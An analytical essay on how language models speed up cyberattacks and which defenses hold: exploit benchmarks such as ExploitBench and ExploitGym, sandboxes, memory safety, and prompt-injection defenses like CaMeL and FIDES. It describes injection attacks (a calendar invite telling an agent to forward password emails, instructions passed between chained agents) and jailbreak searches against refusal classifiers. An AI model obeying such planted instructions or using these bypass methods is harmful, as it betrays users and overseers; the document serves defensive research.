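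Artex can use almost any language model. The attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models from the DeepSeek Flash family, which had no observable guardrails when the attacker described the work as a security test. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found one operation using stolen access keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys.

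The developer took Artex down on October 8, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of them first seen after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers. In a second warning on December 5, the FBI said that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but it gave no count of incidents.

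These attacks provide little evidence of how often criminals turn new patches into exploits. Artex is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. Todd notes in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the intruders often used access that organizations had already granted. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes.

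Martin reports that the NCSC also said standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging, but the attacks it knows of are noisy and easy to detect. Its sample is less likely to include quieter attacks, and the agency warned that future frameworks may be stealthier. Faster attacks also make good practice harder to follow, since an attacker may now find a mistake before the organization corrects it, even if that takes less than a month.

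### Faster patches and machines that can't take them

Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are ready at random times, the average wait for the next release falls from about 15 days to three or four. Mozilla can also release an urgent fix separately. Microsoft still ships most security patches once a month, but it issues the most critical ones separately, and some patches can be installed without a restart.

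Governments are asking for faster patching too. CISA has directed US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. After two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organizations on December 1 to patch within hours and put fewer systems on the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Most organizations patch far more slowly than that. Even in strong programs, 60% to 70% of known exploited flaws are still open after seven days, according to CISO Platform's summary of Verizon's full report. Administrators often test a patch first in case it crashes something they depend on, and many patches require downtime. Skipping the tests would fix flaws sooner but cause more outages.

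Hospitals, factories and makers of embedded devices face tighter limits on patching. Xiao and colleagues point to fixed maintenance windows, guarantees of continuous operation and firmware that only the vendor can change. If a factory stops its machines for maintenance every 90 days, a patch that becomes ready at a random time waits 45 days on average. A medical device whose vendor never issues an update stays vulnerable for as long as the hospital uses it.

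In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 38% of manufacturing breaches, 20% of healthcare breaches and 31% of breaches overall. Healthcare's lower share doesn't mean that hospitals patch well, because the share also depends on how often attackers get in by other means. Verizon also cautions that reporting rules differ between industries.

New Zealand's NCSC advises organizations to assume that attackers will get in, because AI leaves less time to patch. It recommends watching for suspicious behavior, preparing a response plan and reducing what is reachable from the internet. When a machine can't be patched quickly, cutting off unnecessary connections is often the most practical protection, because an attacker has to reach the machine to use the exploit.

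## Memory safety, sandboxes and machine-checked proofs

Structural controls can protect a machine before anyone has found or patched a flaw. But each control depends on assumptions, and an automated attacker can search for cases where those assumptions are false.

### Parameterized queries

A program that uses parameterized queries sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the user whose name is ___". The database interprets the command before it reads the visitor's text, and it uses the text only to fill the blank. Rewriting a payload with a tool such as AdvSQLi doesn't help the attacker, because the database treats every version as a user name.

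The guarantee covers only the blanks, and most databases allow a blank for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If a shop lets visitors choose which column to sort by, its program has to put the column's name directly into the command, so the developers should check it against a short list of allowed names. Some database libraries only imitate parameterized queries. They neutralize special characters in the text and paste it into the command, so the protection again depends on recognizing dangerous characters.

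A simpler failure is to leave a query unconverted. If an application has 500 queries and its developers convert 99% of them, up to five may still be open to injection. An outsider may need many tries to find those five, but a language model that has the source code can read all 500. Few security measures are easier than converting a query, which usually takes minutes and makes no difference that users notice.

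### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, a program can read or write at any address it calculates, so the programmer has to make sure the address is right. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java handle this automatically. The Rust compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and a Rust program stops if it tries to write past the end of a list. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw would probably have made a Rust program stop, which is still a problem, but it would not have written past the end of the list.

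The best evidence on how much this helps comes from Android. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

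One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, but even the top of the 95% confidence range is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. People have also had longer to find flaws in the older code, and it may do different jobs from the newer code. I expect these differences to explain some of the gap, but far less than a factor of 900.

Rust's guarantee does not cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code. Programmers can't avoid unsafe code entirely, because software that controls hardware has to handle raw addresses. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in the unsafe code of a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use these monitors to run several customers' systems on one computer and keep them apart. The flaw let a customer's system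 write into the host computer's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to crash the host, but the model failed to take over the host.

Memory safety also does not prevent logic errors. Smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, typically run in virtual machines that confine each program to its own memory. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested models on 12 smart contract flaws reported since January. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

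### V8's sandbox against nine models

A sandbox limits what an attacker can do with a flaw in the code inside it. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, keeps a page's objects in a reserved region of memory. These objects refer to anything outside the region through a table of permitted entries instead of by raw address, so an attacker who corrupts them should be able to damage only that region. This protection depends on code outside the region never relying on data inside it that an attacker could have changed. A separate sandbox surrounds the whole process that displays the page.

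Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws, with the V8 sandbox and the engine's other standard protections switched on. Each model received the source code and the patch, and had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. Ordinary programs, rather than a language model, checked 16 steps toward a full exploit. For example, to check whether an exploit could read memory outside the sandbox, the grader put a random number there and required the exploit to return it.

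The table counts the flaws on which each of five models reached a given stage in at least one run.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Gained some access outside it | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
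| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

In a second version of the test, the software prompted models that were stuck, stopping early or running out of turns. Mythos Preview then exploited 16 flaws to execute its own code, at $299 a run. Across both versions, which together gave six attempts per flaw, Cheng and colleagues report full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own agent software.

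The sandbox stopped almost every model publicly available last spring, but it stopped Mythos Preview on only 14 of the 35 flaws where the model had gained some control inside. Every model faced the same sandbox and the same flaws, so the chance of getting through depended on the attacker's skill. Greater skill would not have helped if the sandbox had no flaws of its own.

Mythos Preview's 123 runs in the main test cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. An attacker without the patch would presumably have to spend more.

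### Getting out of the browser

Full control of V8 gives an attacker roughly one browser tab, and going further requires escaping the outer sandbox too. The security company XBOW did this in August with an exploit that combined one flaw each in V8, the decoder for an animated image format and Chrome's crash reporter (Dolan-Gavitt, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, 2026). Google paid $250,000 for the exploit. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three flaws.

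Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to develop such an exploit. XBOW's first one took two months, and the one that won the reward took six days. The six-to-nine-month figure is XBOW's own, but the reward is good evidence that the exploit worked.

XBOW ran parallel searches with narrower goals instead of asking one agent to write the whole exploit. Extra layers provide less protection when an attacker can work on each one separately. Suppose a system has three layers and each lets through one try in 1,000. An attacker who can test each layer separately would need about 3,000 tries on average, compared with a billion for one who learns only whether the whole attack worked. Anyone can install Chrome and test its layers one at a time, so the number of tries needed to break them all is closer to the sum of the tries for each layer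 than to the product.

### Protections switched off and on

ExploitBench keeps the protections on, so it can't show how many exploits they prevent. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *ExploitGym*. They collected 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received an input that triggered it but did not receive the patch. It had two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret.

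The researchers first switched off several standard protections. Then they reran the tasks each model had solved, with the protections on:

- **Address randomization** loads a program or kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim.
- **Stack canaries** are secret numbers next to data that a flaw might overwrite. The program stops if a number has changed.
- **The V8 sandbox** confines damage to the region that holds the page's objects.
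- **Limits on user namespaces**, a Linux feature that gives a program extra powers inside a private environment, keep ordinary users away from parts of the kernel.

Each cell gives the number of flaws exploited with protections off, then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Share of exploits remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 29% |
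| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0% |

The protections eliminated most of the exploits, but they worked least well against the strongest model. Some of the drop may be chance, because each model had only one attempt per task and would probably have failed some tasks it had solved if it had repeated them with the protections still off. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in only two of its three runs on flaws it could exploit. But a longer time limit would have helped the attacker. With six hours per task and the protections off, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour.

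The agents often got in through a flaw other than the one they had been assigned. Mythos Preview retrieved 69 of its 226 secrets this way, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 of its 210. A patch for the assigned flaw would not have stopped those attacks. Address randomization and the other protections can make an attack harder whichever flaw it uses, which is their main advantage over patching.

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, though the test conditions may have differed. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. If OpenAI used ExploitGym's default setting, the protections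 were off, so the 48.5% may be weak evidence of how well they hold up against GPT-6 Cyber.

### Six months of safety for Linux

In April, Linux seemed to offer the strongest evidence for layered defenses. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of the kernel with Mythos Preview. The model found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a remote exploit. The researchers attributed this to the kernel's layered defenses.

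Mythos Preview needed only one memory flaw to take over the FreeBSD file server because those layers were missing. FreeBSD did not randomize the kernel's address. Its compiler setting added canaries only to functions that held arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared the array in the vulnerable function as integers, so that function had no canary.

Linux did less well against attackers who could already run programs on the machine. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploits that each combined two to four flaws to take full control. A local attacker can run test programs, observe the results and prepare the kernel's memory, while a remote attacker can usually only send messages and watch the replies.

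The remote barrier did not last long either. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased research model had achieved remote code execution on Linux without any user action and had built a Chrome attack that needed only one click. These were laboratory tests, and the reported flaws now have patches, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). The April result is therefore better read as evidence of Mythos Preview's limits than of Linux's security.

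### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack tedious from those that impose "hard barriers". They expect the first kind to be much weaker against language models, which can work through many dull steps quickly. Their two examples of hard barriers are address randomization in the kernel and W^X, a rule that memory can be writable or executable but never both.

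Address randomization fits this category poorly because it hides information from attackers without taking away any ability. Its protection ends when they learn the address. The same post describes Mythos Preview using one flaw to read the address and another to attack, and a case where the kernel exposes an address by design. Agents in ExploitGym also got past randomization by guessing the few bits of an address they didn't know.

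Guessing can work on the kernel too. On ordinary PCs, Linux loads its kernel code at one of roughly 500 positions. A single blind guess is unlikely to work, and a wrong one usually crashes the machine. If the machine restarted by itself and nobody investigated, an attacker would need about 500 tries on average.

Anthropic's view still has some merit. An attacker who has only a flaw that lets them write to memory, and only one chance to use it, may be stuck until they find a second flaw, which is a much bigger obstacle than a few tedious steps. But the size of that obstacle depends on how easily the attacker can find another flaw, and language models have made that easier, so I would call address randomization strong friction.

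W^X stops an attacker from writing new instructions into memory and running them there. The attacker can still string together instructions already in the program without breaking this rule, as Mythos Preview did on FreeBSD, so defenders need other protections as well.

Another Linux protection, hardened usercopy, failed in a similar way. It restricts which kernel data the system may copy to an ordinary program. Mythos Preview worked out which kinds of memory the check allowed and built an exploit that read only those. The whole exploit took under a day and cost less than $2,000. When judging a barrier, it therefore helps to ask what an attacker could still do if the barrier worked perfectly, and whether knowing a secret would defeat it.

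### Machine-checked proofs

To rule out a type of flaw by proof, the developer states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its memory", and someone writes a proof that the property holds for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step, and the proof's author must revise it if any step is rejected.

This makes proofs a good task for language models. A model can propose a step, see whether the checker accepts it and revise, much as an automated attacker does with a filter. The model's mistakes waste time but don't weaken the result, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Defenders can therefore keep searching for as long as their resources allow.

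Proofs used to take too much work for most software. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for Linux's roughly 40 million lines would take more than 90,000 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in work done with a company called Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. The work compares impressively with the seL4 proof, but that proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while the new ones cover particular security properties. One of them shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with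 a memory error on any input up to a set size.

A proof covers only the conditions it assumes. The FFmpeg flaw appeared only when a frame had more than 65,000 slices, so a proof limited to smaller inputs could have missed it. A proof about single-threaded programs doesn't cover errors that occur when two parts of a program run at once. And a test program may not use the library the way a real application does, which is also a problem for fuzzing.

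Even a complete proof depends on its specification. A login page can be free of memory errors and still admit the wrong person if the specification doesn't state who should get in. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code worked correctly. The proof may not cover attackers who time a computation or exploit a fault in the processor.

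Developers also have to update the proof when they change the code. This used to be a strong argument against using proofs for software that changes daily. The argument is weaker if a model can repair the proof overnight, though someone still has to check that the specification matches what the developers want.

### What it costs to switch

Memory-safe languages take the least effort to adopt in new code. Vander Stoep reported that Rust changes in Android spent 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers rolled them back about a quarter as often. Teams that choose Rust may differ in other ways, but there is no sign in these figures that memory safety slowed the work. Learning a new language and connecting it to old code still take time.

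Google has concentrated on writing new code in Rust because rewriting old code is much more expensive. That strategy assumes that old code has few flaws left to find. Most newly reported bugs in the OSS-Fuzz records came from recent changes, which supports that assumption. But a searcher that can find a 27-year-old flaw makes old code riskier than those records suggest, which strengthens the case for rewriting the parts that handle untrusted data.

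Putting an old program in a sandbox is often quicker than rewriting all of it. Mozilla has sandboxed several of Firefox's C and C++ libraries since 2021. The slowdown can be small. In 2024, V8's developers measured a slowdown of about 1% from their sandbox on typical workloads.

Stricter limits disable features people use. Blocking user namespaces keeps ordinary users from reaching parts of the Linux kernel, but it breaks some container software and can disable a sandbox that browsers rely on. Apple's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack, turns off the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. This prevents attackers from exploiting the compiler, but some websites become slow or stop working.

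## Limiting what a language-model agent may do

Parameterized queries rely on SQL's grammar to separate commands from data, but natural language has no grammar that does this. A language-model agent reads the user's request, the emails it opens and the web pages it visits as one stream of tokens, and its training inclines it to follow instructions wherever they appear. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models separate instructions from data.

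The structural defense is to assume that an attacker can fool the model and to limit what the agent can do as a result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary software around the model has to enforce this because the model can't enforce it itself.

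### How CaMeL handles an email request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system called CaMeL on this principle, and much of the later work extends or tests it. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code and calls the tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension, summarizes the design.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. An outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the user's password-reset emails to a stranger.

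1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or calendar entries. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has a model format the text and emails the result to John.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the calendar, including the hostile invitation. It stores the text as a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
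3. A second model, the quarantined one, formats the schedule. The hidden instruction may fool it, but it has no tools and can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The formatted schedule inherits the calendar's labels. John's address came from the user, so it counts as trusted.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the text against a policy, which is also ordinary code. A policy might refuse to send private data to anyone without permission to read it.

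The password emails are safe because the program has no step that forwards them, and nothing in the calendar can add one. But suppose the user had asked the agent to send the schedule to the address in Monday's meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could change the address without adding a step, so the program alone would not stop the attack. The label shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or ask the user to confirm it.

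### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

In its designers' tests with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The benchmark counted two successes, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain both in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, which CaMeL's designers consider outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

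Later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses on three of AgentDojo's four task areas. Its attacker used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only the success rate of each version as feedback.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attack success, no defense | Adaptive attack success, CaMeL |
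| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

All the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel tasks, so some may again be quoted hotel reviews. CaMeL also lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points, compared with seven in the original test. The models in this test are smaller than o3 and probably write worse plans.

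The policies seem to account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 67% with the policies off and 37.5% with them on, though both figures are rough with so few tasks. Across two models, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. The fixed plan therefore stopped nearly all of these attacks. In two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. However, the attacks came from AgentDojo's fixed set, and the policies would matter more against an attacker who focused on changing recipients and amounts.

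A narrower check can keep most of the protection while letting the agent complete more tasks. ROPE, a defense from some of AutoDojo's designers, checks only where the sensitive parts of each action came from. On GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the task completion rate by seven percentage points, compared with 40 for CaMeL, and 4.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it.

In tests with fixed attacks, filters can appear to balance security and task completion better than limits on the agent do. On newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through, and agents using it completed 90% of tasks. An attacker who could adapt to PromptArmor might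 succeed much more often, as attackers did against the filters Nasr and colleagues tested.

### Work that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks from the user's request alone. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the site may then email a one-time code.

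CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four main models, while an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is weak evidence of security when it completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed plan. Missing policies may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks because it needs so many policies written specifically for them.

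Undefended agents are most vulnerable to attack on open-ended requests, which are also where users lose the most from a fixed plan. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini with no defense, the fixed attack succeeded in 88% of cases where the text determined what to do, as in a request to carry out everything on an online to-do list, and in 43% of cases where the request specified everything.

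A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing a branch for each. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that look at a screen and click. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and included steps for closing cookie notices and recovering from failed clicks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without the restriction.

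CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies off on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But better planning can't help when a necessary step depends on something the planner can't foresee.

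### Simpler designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents that give up some flexibility for security. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the list doesn't cover, and any reasoning about results |
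| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | Changing course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free text or a view across documents |
| Dual model | A planner directs a toolless model that reads the data, and handles its output only by variable name | The planner's own judgment of what the text says |
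| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, which may call toolless models | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that could have improved the reply |

The action selector gives the strongest protection against hostile data because the model never reads that data. It suits a shop's chatbot that can link to an order or open the password page, and it resembles Ranum's list of valid addresses for a bank. Map-reduce suits sorting files into categories. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, a hostile file can be wrongly included but can't affect the answers for other files.

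Context minimization guards against hostile users, whom the other patterns mostly don't stop. For example, a customer asking for a car's price might include an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes the quote.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on outside text. That is plausible for sending a schedule but less so for shopping, where the next step often depends on what the website shows.

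### Adaptive tests and products

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, warn that most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, in which a language model writes rules for the agent's tools and ordinary code enforces them. The attack described the harmful action as routine and already approved, to get the rule-writing model to allow it.

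Averaged over three task areas, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%, perhaps because its softer wording persuaded the agent less often. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack template.

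AutoDojo's test of CaMeL is broader, but its attacker had only six rounds of rewriting, compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search, and had no information about which defense it faced. More rewording should help little against a correct policy. A determined attacker would instead look for mistakes in the policy or ways to do harm with the permitted actions, and neither test searched thoroughly for those.

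Products have started to limit what agents may do. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, now includes a system called FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through every tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the research behind it, tested FIDES against one of the standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

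### When the policy or its labels are wrong

Someone has to decide which data to trust, and a mistake in that decision undermines every later check. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a hostile website passes the attacker's words to the planner. In the deployed form of FIDES, according to Narisetty and colleagues, content that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted, which is an example of what Ranum called "default permit".

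Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

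One fix passes outside text through a separate channel that the next planner can't read. Across five models, AgentDojo-style attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the fix.

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. It marks a variable as secret when the program changes it because of secret data, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL's retry loop can also leak another bit on each attempt, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. The attacker doesn't write the program, so they could exploit either leak only if the program happened to contain the right pattern. Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter, with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of tracking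 mistake.

Policies are also harder to write for some tools than for others. In *INFUSE* (2026), a CaMeL-style control adapted to a command line did not measurably reduce attack success on any of five models, though the result covers only that adaptation. Command lines are likely difficult because they can read, delete or send almost anything, while a tool that only sends email has only a few parts to check.

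### When the user approves too readily

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL can request the user's approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful user could miss private data hidden in an email as invisible characters, and reviewing an email by voice is harder still. These concerns aren't based on measurements of how often users make such mistakes.

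Requiring user approval turns part of a structural control back into a filter, with the user as the classifier. If a user wrongly approves one malicious request in 50, an attacker who can trigger 100 such requests has an 87% chance of getting at least one approved. Asking less often may keep users more alert. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest letting the agent read ordinary data after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing email.

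### False text within permitted actions

The hostile invitation in the schedule example can't redirect the email, but it can change what the email says, so John might receive a false meeting time or a request to approve something he shouldn't. A planted document can also make the agent give the user a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from what the system is meant to prevent, because no forbidden action takes place.

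False information can also make an agent take a harmful branch that its plan allows. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan said to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it, which opened the attacker's site. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking a second model, but an attacker can try to fool those checks too.

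The limits of restricting an agent are clearest in payments. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the planner state in advance which untrusted data a task may use. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Forbidding the agent to use anything from the file would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill. The label records that the account number came from a file, which is true of both the genuine bill and the forged one.

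## What the cases share and what they imply for the next few years

The table lists one search against each main kind of defense, with the conditions the searcher worked under.

| Defense | Searcher | Feedback per try | Budget or effort | Result | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModSecurity, SQL injection | RAT | Blocked or passed | 142 failed tries on average, about 2 minutes | A first bypass | Request passed the firewall, with no application behind it |
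| Programs on OSS-Fuzz | Coverage-guided fuzzers | New code reached, or an error | About one session a day, for years | A bug in about 2% of later sessions | Any error |
| GPT-4o's refusals | Best-of-N | Only when to stop | 10,000 tries per request | 89% of requests | Harmful answer, checked by hand |
| Seven added defenses on AgentDojo | Evolutionary search | The response and a score | 800 queries per goal | 71% to 99% of goals on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent took the attacker's action |
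| Anthropic's classifiers, late 2025 | Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Blocked or passed | About 660,000 queries, $330 | One universal jailbreak | Answers to most questions in a forbidden area |
| OpenBSD's code | Mythos Preview | Source code and test results | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, at worst a crash | A demonstrated flaw |
| Firefox, after a fix became public | Mythos Preview | The fix and test results | Three attempts at each of 18 flaws | 8 exploits, the first in under an hour | Read a secret file on the old version only |
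| V8's sandbox | Mythos Preview | Source code, the patch and test results | Three runs at each of 41 flaws, about $25,000 | Full control on 18 | Ran its own code |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | Language model rewriting injections | Success rate of each version | Six rounds | 0% to 1.8% of attacks | Agent took the attacker's action |

The table doesn't rank the defenses, because success means something different in each row. A request that gets past ModSecurity may do nothing to a database, while a Firefox exploit had to read a file that JavaScript can't normally reach. The attackers' effort also varies. CaMeL faced six rounds of rewriting and Anthropic's classifiers faced 660,000 queries, so CaMeL's low figure comes from a much less persistent attacker.

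### What sets time to bypass

Feedback made one of the largest measured differences. RAT received only a pass-or-fail result for each request, yet needed about a hundredth as many tries as random picking. An attacker learns most from results that are hard to predict. A result carries one bit of information if passing and failing are equally likely, but only about 0.0015 bits on average if one try in 10,000 passes. An attacker who can find inputs near a filter's threshold, where it blocks about half, therefore learns nearly 700 times as much from each try as one whose inputs pass once in 10,000 tries. Hiding the filter's confidence score slows this attacker down, but they can still learn from which inputs get through.

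The number of tries allowed matters most when the attacker has to use the defender's own service, because the defender can limit queries and ban accounts. An attacker who can download the software is limited only by budget.

Attackers also benefit from being able to write the same attack in many ways. If a sentence has ten places where the writer can choose among five equivalents, it can be written in 5^10, or nearly 10 million, ways. SQL and English both allow this, and filters that match wording did badly in both. Filters did better when they matched something the attacker couldn't reword, such as the name of the attack's target or the technical content of a weapons answer.

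Any filter can stop more attacks by blocking more harmless use, so its strength depends on how many false alarms the defender can tolerate. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the AgentDojo filters, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Weapons classifiers can be stricter than cyber classifiers because they have fewer legitimate questions to let through.

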